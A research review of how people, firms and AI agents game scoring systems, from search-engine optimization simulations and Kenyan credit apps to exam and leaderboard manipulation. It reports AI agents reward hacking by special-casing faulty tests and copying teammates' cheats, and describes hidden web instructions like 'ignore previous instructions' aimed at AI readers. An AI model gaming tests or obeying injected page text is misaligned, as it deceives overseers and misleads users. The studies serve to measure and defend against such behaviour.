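Owners can also imitate general features of successful pages, such as their length, without copying any text. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated 20 rounds of this with documents from C-SEO Bench. They used 20 queries in each of its six domains, with five to ten documents per query. A round goes as follows:

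1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times, reading them in a different order each time, and the program averages the ranks.
2. **Infer.** The program measures 25 features of each document, such as word count, number of paragraphs and density of citations. It labels the top 10 percent of documents as winners and fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict which documents win. The five features with the largest weights form the winning profile, with the winners' average values as targets.
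3. **Rewrite.** The program picks about 29 percent of the other documents at random, and GPT-5.4-mini rewrites them to bring them closer to the targets. Its instructions forbid inventing facts.
4. **Evaluate.** At the start and after every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The three models come from different companies because language models tend to favour their own writing.

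Rewritten documents move towards the winning profile by design, so Gao and colleagues test whether closeness to the profile still indicates quality. They use Spearman's correlation between a document's closeness to the profile and its quality score. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the documents by closeness gives the same order as ranking them by quality, and 0 would mean that closer documents don't tend to be better or worse.

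| Domain | Correlation at start | After 20 rounds | Change | Average quality, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail products | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | 3.51, 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | −0.067 | 2.27, 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | −0.018 | 3.02, 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | −0.107 | 2.91, 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | 2.20, 2.19 |
| Debates | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | 3.03, 3.03 |

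The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, so looking like a winner became a weaker sign of quality. The documents' quality changed little in most domains and rose for retail products.

Twenty rounds of rewriting by a language model might weaken the correlation even if the documents weren't imitating winners. To check this, Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen targets instead of the winners' features. The correlation changed by +0.001 for retail products (−0.047 in the main simulation), +0.014 for debates (−0.065) and −0.036 for news (−0.104). This suggests that most of the decline comes from imitating winners.

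The effect is small, though, and the measurements are noisy. The strongest initial correlation was only 0.202. For debates, the correlation before any rewriting had happened was 0.104 in the main simulation and 0.050 in a variant that differed only in how the program chose documents to rewrite. That gap is almost as large as the decline over 20 rounds. For news, the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, so stopping the simulation there would have shown an increase.

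The consistency across domains is better evidence than any single figure. If each domain were as likely to rise as to fall, all six would fall only one time in 64. Together with the control, this makes a real effect likely, but its size in any one domain is uncertain.

The documents hardly became more alike, and in retail they became slightly less so, although the H in CHASE stands for homogenization. The result probably differs from that of Mordo and colleagues' competitions because the agents there could read the winning text, whereas GPT-5.4-mini gets only a list of target values and has to keep each document's facts.

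Using AI as the judge also adds some uncertainty. Three people scored 60 of the documents, and their scores had a correlation of 0.58 with Claude's. Another Claude model checked 3,472 rewrites and found invented facts in 3.4 percent. It compared each rewrite only with the previous version, so this rate doesn't count facts invented in earlier rewrites. A document that never wins is rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. If the errors are independent, nearly a fifth of such documents would pick up at least one invented fact.

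### A market that settles in a worse place

The owners in *CHASE* have no memory, since the program picks documents at random. In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) give each website its own AI agent and let some of these agents learn from experience. In their simulation, WildRegistry, each of 100 websites writes a profile of itself in at most 75 words. A user's agent reads the profiles and picks a few sites, whose agents search their own documents and send some back. A final model then writes an answer and cites the documents it used. The user's agent therefore has to choose a site before seeing what that site can deliver.

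The requests are real queries from a search service for AI research agents, replayed in their original order. The main experiment covers 4,675 requests over 60 active days. Ten of the 100 sites adapt, and the rest never change their profiles. At the end of each day, an adapting site can add phrases from its own history to its profile to try to get more citations. It has a record of which requests it received and whether the answers cited its documents, but no information about its rivals.

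The adapters' exposure (their share of citations, with more weight for those near the top) rose from about 5.1 to 7.6 percent of the total, a relative increase of 48.6 percent. The quality of the user agent's choices fell from 51.91 to 50.66 on a version of nDCG that runs from 0 to 100.

The market then settled, with adapting sites changing the phrases in their profiles on about 39 percent of days in the first third of the run but only 2.5 percent in the last 20 days. Guo and colleagues compare this to the stable models of performative prediction, since further updates change almost nothing even though a better outcome exists. However, they didn't test whether a single site could gain by switching to a different method, so this may not be an equilibrium in the usual sense.

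Users got worse results because the adapters displaced sites that would have served them better. The adapters' contribution to the quality score rose by 0.72 points, while the contribution of the other 90 sites fell by 1.97. The loss was concentrated in requests for which no adapter had anything relevant.

A test with only one round of changes would have missed this. In a shorter 30-day comparison, Guo and colleagues had the ten sites rewrite their profiles once, using four methods from earlier research, such as keyword stuffing. Two methods left exposure about the same and two reduced it. Only the sites that kept learning from their own results gained substantially, and only their rewriting harmed users.

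The harm varies a lot between runs. Two repeats of the 60-day simulation gave losses of 1.15 and 0.40 points, so the headline figure of 1.25 is the largest of three. When Qwen played all the agents instead of DeepSeek V4-Flash, rewriting didn't reduce quality. GPT-4o assigned the relevance grades behind these scores. A person who regraded 96 documents gave 56 of them the same grade, and almost all the others differed by only one step on a four-step scale.

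The 30-day runs also give a rough idea of what happens as more sites adapt. The loss was 1.60 points with the original ten adapters, 1.98 with a different ten and 2.46 with thirty, so tripling the number of adapters increased the harm by only a quarter to a half. The average gain per adapter didn't shrink, however. It was about 0.17 percentage points of exposure with thirty adapters, compared with 0.10 with the original ten. This doesn't prove that gains grow with adoption, because the thirty were a different set of sites, but the seventy sites that didn't adapt were still losing citations to those that did.

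### Rewarding sites for what they deliver

Guo and colleagues' remedy, Delivery-Evidence Credit, uses the platform's records of which documents ended up in answers. It has two parts:

- **Credit** looks for similar past requests where an answer cited the site's documents. If it finds one, it attaches that example to the site's profile before the user's agent chooses.
- **Withhold** removes a site from the agent's selection if the site has changed its profile since registering, and if the agent has picked it at least twice for similar requests without ever citing it. One of the freed places can go to the next site in the agent's ranking that has a relevant citation.

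In one case, a user asked about the history of golf tourism in Spain. The user's agent picked Academia.edu, which had added "research" and "sustainability" to its profile but had repeatedly failed to fulfill similar requests. Withhold removed it and the *Guardian*, which had already supplied a useful article on Spanish golf courses, took its place.

| Over 60 days | Selection quality | Adapters' exposure |
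|---|---|---|
| No site adapts | 51.91 | 5.11 |
| Ten sites adapt | 50.66 | 7.60 |
| with Withhold only | 50.87 | 7.14 |
| with Credit only | 52.06 | 6.36 |
| with both | 52.80 | 7.34 |

With both parts, users did better than if no site had adapted, and the sites that adapted kept about 90 percent of their extra exposure. Some of the improvement probably comes from the user's agent having more information, which would help even if every profile were honest.

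Guo and colleagues combine the two columns into a single welfare gain,

*G* = (*Q* − *Q*₀) + *λ*(*E* − *E*₀),

where *Q* is selection quality, *E* is the adapters' exposure, and *Q*₀ and *E*₀ are their values when ten sites adapt without the remedy. The weight *λ* is the quality lost per unit of exposure gained when the sites started adapting, which is 1.25/2.49, or about 0.5. The remedy raises quality by 2.14 and lowers exposure by 0.26, so *G* is 2.14 − 0.13 = 2.01 points.

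This formula counts only the adapters' exposure. Because the sites split the citations in an answer, the adapters' gains come at the expense of the other 90, and a measure of everyone's welfare shouldn't count that transfer as a benefit. The improvement in selection quality is easier to interpret and makes up nearly all of the 2.01 points anyway.

The remedy also changed what sites wrote in their profiles. Guo and colleagues call a claim unbacked if no answer to a matching request had ever cited the site's documents. By the end, the share of unbacked claims was 43.8 percent lower than without the remedy, although the sites were still trying to maximize their exposure and nobody had told them to be more honest. They received more requests on subjects where they had already been successful, which gave them more successes to draw on when they next revised their profiles. When the researchers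 gave the user's agent these profiles without any attached evidence, its choices were 2.47 points better than with profiles written without the remedy.

Simpler remedies did badly in the 30-day comparison. One filter deleted typical marketing phrases. Seven of the sites that never adapted had such phrases in their profiles and none of the adapting sites did, so the filter weakened only sites that weren't gaming the system. Another remedy ranked sites by how often answers had cited them overall, and selection quality dropped from 51.01 to 41.95. A site with an excellent record on medicine may be useless for golf, which is why Credit looks for similar requests.

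The remedy has loopholes that the simulated sites couldn't exploit. Withhold applies only to sites that have changed their profiles, so a site that exaggerated from the day it registered would never trigger it. WildRegistry has no newcomers, and all 100 sites start with ordinary descriptions. Credit also treats a citation as proof of delivery, but owners can edit their documents to attract citations, as in the previous section.

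Guo and colleagues tested part of this by letting the adapters rewrite their documents as well as their profiles. Over 30 days, the remedy raised selection quality from 50.94 to 51.97, still below the 52.61 users got when no site adapted.

### Platforms that respond and owners who plan ahead

The ranking model in *CHASE* and the model that chooses sites in WildRegistry never change, whereas real platforms retrain their models and rewrite their rules. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) simulates five rounds in which a platform and the people optimizing content for it respond to each other. A defence written into the model's prompt had lost its effect by the second round, and deleting suspicious keywords did almost nothing at any stage. Rewarding content that the platform could verify remained more effective.

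Guo and colleagues adapted that reward to website profiles and tested it in WildRegistry for 30 days. It improved selection quality by only 0.2 points, and the adapters ended up with less exposure than if they had never adapted. A defence that works in one simulated market may therefore do little in another.

The simulated owners are also short-sighted. In *CHASE*, they follow the current winning profile without considering what their rivals will do next. In WildRegistry, every adapting site follows the same instructions and learns only from its own past. A real owner might keep a trick secret so that rivals don't copy it, retaliate against a competitor, or open a new site when the old one has a poor record. Some of these tactics would make things worse for users and others might not, so it isn't clear whether the simulations overstate or understate the harm to users.

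Longer runs wouldn't settle this, because a market that has stabilized can start changing again when owners get better tools. Guo and colleagues repeated the 60-day simulation with a less restricted rewriting method, which could add more than eight phrases to a profile. The profiles stabilized again, but this time selection quality was 2.23 points below its original level.

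## People and firms gaming real scoring systems

The simulated site owners in the previous section adapt because someone programmed them to. Real people may not realize they can game a system, may misread its rule, or may prefer to spend their time on other things. Researchers have studied what people actually do by paying them to game a system built for the purpose, and by searching the records of systems in real use for signs of gaming.

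### An app that pays people to look rich

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that assess them by how they use their phones, and people have learned to exploit such lenders. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that one man studied a lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app that imitates these lenders and installed it on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the app from making real loans, so it paid people based on its predictions about them. For example, a participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the app predicted from her calls and texts that she had a high income. Her payment was supposed to depend on her true income, so anything she gained by using her phone differently was an error.

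Before testing any such rule, the researchers measured how hard each behaviour is to change. In some weeks, participants were paid the same amount whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, or deducted money for it. The researchers chose both the behaviour and the price at random, so people assigned a high price were similar on average to people assigned a low one, and any difference in what they did came from the price.

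To turn these responses into costs, suppose that a woman normally sends *x*₀ texts a week, and that sending *x* instead costs her ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)² in time and trouble. If the app pays *β* per text, she will choose the *x* that maximizes

*βx* − ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)².

She keeps adding texts until one more would cost her as much as it earns, which happens at

*x* = *x*₀ + *β*/*c*.

The more people respond to the price, the lower the estimate of *c*. For outgoing texts, *c* is estimated at 0.035, so a price of one US cent per text leads to about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, *c* is 0.48, and one cent per call leads to only two extra calls. It is harder to arrange to receive a call than to make one, and almost impossible to change average call length at these prices.

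People also differ in their ability to game a scoring system. Those at the 90th percentile could change their behaviour about twice as easily as those at the 10th. Little of this difference was visible in advance, since people who described themselves as good with technology were only 9 percent better at gaming the system.

### A rule that expects to be gamed

A standard rule pays *α* + *βx*, with *α* and *β* chosen to fit people's normal behaviour. Once people respond to it, someone with gaming ability *g* receives

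*α* + *βx*₀ + *gβ*²/*c*.

The last term is the amount gaming adds to the payment. If *g* were the same for everyone, this amount would be too, and the institution could subtract it from *α*. But *g* varies and the institution can't see it, so two people with the same income end up with different payments.

Because *β* is squared, lowering the weight on a behaviour reduces this problem quickly. At one cent per text, a person with *g* = 1 gains 29 cents from gaming and a person with *g* = 2 gains 57. At half a cent per text, they gain 7 and 14 cents, so the gap between them shrinks by three-quarters.

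The strategy-robust estimator, as Björkegren and colleagues call their method, chooses *α* and *β* to minimize the average squared error after people have responded:

E[(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x*₀ + *gβ*/*c*))²],

where *y* is the payment the person ought to get. It gives up some accuracy on honest behaviour to gain accuracy on gamed behaviour. It doesn't simply discard whatever is easy to game, because a small weight on an easily changed behaviour can still be informative. If the people who are good at gaming also tend to be the ones the institution is looking for, the method may even raise the weight.

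These are the rules for predicting income, in US cents. The standard rule comes from LASSO, a common method that keeps only the most useful predictors.

| Behaviour | Cost *c* | Standard rule pays | Robust rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing call | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing text | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming text | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

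The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to fake, and cuts the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters.

The researchers then used both kinds of rule to guess income, intelligence and several other characteristics. They told some participants only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

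| Rule | Typical error when secret | Typical error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. If the institution switched to the robust rule when it disclosed the formula, error was only 9.3 percent higher than under the secret standard rule. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put this increase at about 8 percent. The robust rule's own error was about 11 percent higher when disclosed than when secret.

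The estimates are imprecise. Their standard errors give a range of about 11 to 35 percent for the 23 percent figure and about 1 to 18 percent for the 9.3 percent figure. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance. The rules were also weak predictors, since phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income even when nobody had a reason to game the rules.

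### How well people gamed it

The researchers' model predicted the robust rule's error after disclosure well ($4.02, compared with an actual $4.13) but overestimated the standard rule's. It predicted $7.78, more than twice the error on honest behaviour, when the actual error was $4.64. A tester who relied on simulated best responses would have greatly exaggerated the damage to the standard rule. One possible reason is that people find it harder to follow a formula with several parts than to send more texts at a fixed price.

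When Björkegren and colleagues left hidden differences in people's gaming ability out of their model, it predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than assuming that nobody gamed at all. Accuracy in Kenya suffered because some people could move their scores further than others. A one-attacker test would miss this because it measures only how far one person can move her score.

Participants who didn't know the formula were bad at guessing it. Only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that the app rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent for participants who could see the formula. Many of the individual estimates are too noisy to mean much, but the contrast is large. Secrecy therefore worked in this experiment, but the conditions favoured it. Participants had only a week to respond, whereas a lender's customers can share what they learn for months.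 Also, nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later got a secret challenge for the same one.

The usual alternative is to keep retraining the standard rule on people's latest behavior. When the researchers simulated this with their cost estimates for Kenya, the retrained rule was almost as good as the robust one after about four rounds, then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than it would have been without retraining. This is the kind of instability identified as a risk in the theory of performative prediction, simulated here with costs measured from real people.

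Measuring costs takes months of expensive experiments, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, the predicted errors in the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* suggest that a rule based on the guesses would achieve about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement for predicting income, but none of it for predicting intelligence.

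Participants didn't compete with each other. Under the pay formula in the appendix, each earned between 50 and 1,000 shillings based on their own phone use. A participant who made ten extra calls earned the same whether or not the other 1,556 did too. The experiment therefore shows how the composition of a population affects a rule, but not how interaction between people does. Borrowers would compete for loans if a lender had a fixed amount to lend, and they would get better at gaming the rule over time if they shared tips.

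### Officials who knew the formula

In deployed systems, the stakes are larger and people have more time to adapt, but nobody assigns the incentives at random. Researchers therefore have to infer gaming from patterns in the scores, most often a cluster on the favourable side of a cutoff.

In the 1990s, Colombia began giving each poor family a score from 0 to 100, based on a questionnaire about its housing, income and education. City families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidized health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover examined the records of about 18 million people whom local governments interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

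Until 1997, the scores showed no clear jump at the cutoff of 47. Some time after July of that year, the central government gave local officials the scoring formula. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap kept growing.

The records also contain cruder signs of fraud. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same place and month. Of these, 97 percent scored below the cutoff and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. When the researchers recalculated everyone's score from the recorded answers, the results mostly matched the recorded scores, so the cheats had usually changed the answers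 and let the software calculate the score.

A lopsided distribution of scores can arise without cheating. The formula might produce some scores more often than others, a recession in 1999 made people poorer, and officials might have visited richer districts first. Camacho and Conover checked each of these explanations. The most convincing check uses separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers didn't determine anyone's benefits. The distribution of scores calculated from these surveys is smooth at 47.

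The surveys also give a rough idea of what the distribution would have looked like without gaming. By comparing this with the actual distribution, the researchers estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7 percent of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it's much less certain than the jump itself.

Families in Colombia may have lied, but the evidence points mainly to officials, who could change thousands of records with little more effort than changing one. The standard model of strategic classification doesn't fit this case well, because it assumes that applicants change their own features. The officials' motive also differed from that of applicants. The jump was larger where elections for mayor were close, but only in the six months before a vote, which suggests that politicians were trading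 eligibility for support. In the abstract of the version they published in 2011, Camacho and Conover accordingly stress information and incentives, alongside culture, as causes of corruption.

A security test that looked for lying applicants could have missed most of this. Counting changed records would also be a poor way to estimate how many people cheated, since one office may have changed 45,000 records.

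The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but gaming continued. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that found individuals manipulating the second system.

### Teachers who marked their own school's exams

High school students in New York must pass a set of state exams to graduate, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65 points out of 100. Until 2012, teachers at each student's own school marked the exams. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied the results in New York City in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019).

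Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised more than 40 percent of the scores in core subjects that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff. The raised scores made up about 6 percent of all exams. Schools had to re-mark maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64, a rule that was meant to improve accuracy but probably made manipulation easier. When the state ordered schools to stop re-marking in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80 percent. In 2012, teachers from other schools took over the marking, and manipulation disappeared.

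This is stronger evidence than the jump alone, because the reforms kept the exam but changed who could alter a score. The later results therefore show what the earlier ones would probably have looked like if teachers had marked honestly. Few deployed systems allow such a comparison.

Manipulation was common everywhere, but the rate varied a lot between schools. At schools near the bottom of the range, teachers raised about 24 percent of the scores close enough to matter, compared with almost 60 percent near the top. Neither pressure on schools to get good results nor performance pay explained the difference. The rate depended partly on which teachers were marking, and Dee and colleagues conclude that many of them wanted to help their students. A model in which people game a system only for their own benefit would leave out this motive.

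When teachers raised students' scores above a cutoff, the students were 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate but 9.8 points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma. Some of them had presumably moved on before learning the basics.

### Scores without a jump

Jagadeesan and colleagues, who object to assuming perfect rationality, point to two systems that lack the expected jump in the number of scores just above a cutoff. American credit scores from 2003, which run from 300 to 850, showed no visible jump at 620, a cutoff lenders commonly used for their better loans. The review site Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant with an average just above a rounding threshold appears half a star better than one just below it. This gives owners a reason to post fake reviews, but an earlier study found no significant jump at the thresholds.

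A comparison of all four systems suggests an explanation:

| System | Who could change the score | Could they hit an exact score? | Jump at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia before 1998 | Local officials | Hard without the formula | None clear |
| Colombia from 1998 | Local officials | Yes | Yes |
| New York exams, 2004–2010 | Teachers at the student's school | Yes | Yes |
| New York exams from 2012 | Students | No | No |
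| Credit scores | Borrowers | Not reliably | No |
| Yelp ratings | Owners and reviewers | Not reliably | No |

The number of scores jumps at a cutoff when someone knows the scoring formula and controls the result. New York students had as much reason as their teachers to want a score of 65, but they couldn't aim for exactly 65 because they never saw the chart that converts answers into a score.

The smooth distributions are good evidence against the claim that everyone games these systems precisely, but weak evidence against gaming in general. If every borrower found a trick that added ten points, the whole distribution would move up by ten points and stay just as smooth. Restaurant owners who post a few fake reviews without knowing exactly where their average will land would also leave the distribution smooth. Lenders also use different cutoffs and look at more than the score, which would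 blur a jump in the distribution even if borrowers were carefully aiming for a particular score.

### Messages to AI systems on the public web

Website owners can write instructions that only an AI system is likely to read, such as a hidden line telling it to ignore its previous instructions and recommend the site. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The search engine experiments earlier in this report show that manipulating an AI system through a web page can work. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examines how many sites have tried prompt injection.

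They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a large public snapshot of the web from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. Many matches were harmless, such as articles explaining the technique, so two reviewers sorted them with the help of software. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (roughly, websites). Targeted searches of two other databases brought the total to about 15,300.

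Injections are very rare as a proportion of the web, although Khodayari and colleagues call the practice widespread. Their figures work out to about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts. Most injections come from a few sources copying a few texts, and 54 templates account for 95 percent of all injections.

Site operators were responsible for about 81 percent of the injections in the web snapshot, people who had posted material such as job advertisements on someone else's site for 18 percent, and people writing comments for 2 percent. The number of affected pages can therefore differ greatly from the number of decisions to inject. An operator who adds a line to every page may affect thousands of pages with one decision, while each affected page on a job site may come from a different employer.

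Only about 1,500 of the injections, or one in ten, were meant to improve or damage a reputation. One site had 541 copies of a message telling AI systems that the site was the authoritative source on its subject and that they shouldn't trust any other. Around 4,000 injections were meant to protect content from AI systems, and 3,000 to expose automated visitors. One of the most common templates is a request for random numbers, which a human visitor would be unlikely to supply.

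In 5,200 trials, the researchers asked 13 models to summarize pages containing prompt injections. Smaller models obeyed the injections up to 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the format preserved the page's structure, so that a model could tell a hidden comment from the main text.

Khodayari and colleagues' survey searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so it is a good count of the crude method. It couldn't find the ordinary-looking claims that worked best for Caville and colleagues' attacker, because they don't contain such phrases. The survey therefore gives little evidence of how many owners have rewritten their pages in subtler ways.

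A rate for the whole web is also a poor guide to any particular contest. If 8 pages in a million contain an injection, almost no search is affected on average. But if those pages are mostly advertisements for the same kind of job, the adoption rate could be high among the ten pages that an AI system reads for one query. The experiments that varied the number of manipulators suggest that this local rate is the one that matters.

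### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI developers also face public scoring. Some well-known leaderboards rank chatbots by the votes of people who compare two chatbots' answers, without knowing which chatbot wrote which, and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) is about developers who privately tested many variants of a model on such a leaderboard.

Testing many variants helps a developer even if none is better than the others, because every score includes some luck. Suppose five developers have equally good models and the highest score wins. If each submits one model, each has a 20 percent chance of winning. If one developer tests ten equally good variants and publishes only the best score, ten of the 14 scores are hers, so her chance rises to 71 percent and each of the others' falls to 7 percent.

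| Developers who test ten variants | Chance of winning for each of them | Chance for each of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | – | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 71% | 7% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 2.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 20% | – |

The first of the five developers to test ten variants raises its chance of taking the top rank by 51 percentage points, while the last to do so gains less than 18. A test with one manipulator would therefore overstate the fifth developer's gain. It would also miss the effect on a small laboratory that can afford to submit only one model. When the other four each test ten variants, that laboratory's chance falls from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, although it has changed nothing and its model is as good as theirs. When all five test ten variants, their chances are equal again, but every published score is too high.

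In practice the variants usually differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly ordinary product development. The leaderboard could remove the advantage due to luck by discarding the votes from private testing and scoring the chosen variant again with new votes. A variant that voters really preferred would keep its advantage, even if it was better only at pleasing voters.

People who bet on a ranking can have a reason to manipulate it, as developers do. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a post on the security company's blog, describes betting markets on positions in the Arena leaderboard, which ranks AI models. A bettor could profit from rigging the votes for a model that she neither built nor uses. The post shows that this motive exists, but not that anyone has acted on it. Still, a tester listing the likely manipulators of a leaderboard would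 probably include developers but overlook bettors.

### Gaming that leaves no trace

All records of this kind undercount gaming by an unknown amount. Suppose an auditor finds fraud in 1 percent of applications. The true rate is 1.25 percent if her checks catch 80 percent of fraud and 20 percent if they catch 5 percent, and her records don't show which is the case.

The share of gaming that an evaluator catches also changes as people adapt. If a later survey of the web found fewer hidden instructions, site owners might have given up, or they might have switched to unsupported praise. Colombian officials who copied one set of answers 45,000 times were easy to catch. If they had instead changed a single answer for each family slightly over the limit, the only evidence would have been a jump in the number of families just under it, and they might have hidden even that by varying the final scores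 enough.

Measuring the harm done by gaming requires knowing how the system would have worked without it, so even a complete count of gaming wouldn't be enough. Researchers could make this comparison in Kenya using the weeks with flat payments, in Colombia using surveys with no benefits attached, and in New York using a change in who marked the exams. Björkegren and colleagues also mention a nationwide experiment in Indonesia, in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey. Credit scores, Yelp and the web have no such comparison. If every restaurant has bought a few fake reviews, the ranking of restaurants might be almost right or badly wrong, and no one can tell which from the ratings alone.

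The New York comparison also has a limit, which Dee and colleagues point out. They can estimate how a student was affected when a teacher raised their score, but not how the practice affected the school system as a whole. If employers learn that teachers raise many borderline scores to a pass, a diploma may be worth less to everyone who has one, including those who passed on their own. Schools may also teach borderline students differently if they expect to be able to adjust the marks.

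## AI agents that learn exploits from one another

It is easier to study how exploits spread among AI agents than among people, who seldom leave a record of who taught them to game a real scoring system. Researchers can log what an agent reads and writes, and can run the same agent many times with and without a cheating teammate.

The agents in this section work on tasks that a program grades. When an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking. Agents often work in teams and read one another's code, so when one agent finds a flaw, the others may soon be able to exploit it too.

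### One cheat in the team's record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing a program that recognized the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer.

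When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Before submitting, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled by whether the tests had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. In later rounds, 94 percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

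Testing each agent alone would miss exploits that spread by copying, because a lone agent has nobody to copy. Suppose 16 agents each have a 7 percent chance of cheating in the first round. A tester who has only seen them work alone will expect about one cheat per round. But there is a 69 percent chance that at least one of the 16 cheats, and if 94 percent of the team then copy it, the second round will have about ten cheats on average.

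But teammates account for only part of the gap between 7 and 94 percent. The agents in teams had also read that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Vaid also removed it from the instructions of agents in teams with an empty record, and only 4 of 68 cheated. A tester could have found much of the problem by giving a single agent the team's instructions.

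The figures of 94 and 4 percent also come from teams that went different ways by themselves. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on than others, and those would produce both the first cheat and more copies of it. A fairer comparison comes from an experiment in which Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
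| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, and most of it comes from the first cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or tasks, since Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

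Agents were also much more likely to copy a cheat that another agent had written (48 of 84) than one that the experimenters had written (11 of 84). Testers who plant their own cheats could therefore badly underestimate how readily agents copy cheats from one another.

### Why agents copy

An accepted cheat shows other agents how to cheat, and it also suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid found evidence that both matter.

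Changing the recorded outcome of the same cheat gave evidence that apparent permission encourages agents to cheat. When the record labeled the cheat "accepted", 96 percent of agents copied it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68 percent did. Among agents working alone, who had no example to copy and had read only that passing code is accepted, 44 percent cheated.

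But agents also copied cheats that nobody had approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated. So catching a cheat doesn't stop it from spreading if other agents can still read the code.

Cheating carried over to new problems, at least within one conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70 percent cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was also empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

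### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On another problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule. Whether a cheat spreads can therefore depend on the task, so the 44 percent isn't a general rate of spread.

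When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12 percent of agents in their networks cheated after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. In a smaller experiment where agents saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. Then 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

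About 80 percent of the agents in these experiments ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The task is also artificial because an honest agent can never pass the tests. Most programming jobs have a correct solution that passes them, which gives agents less reason to cheat.

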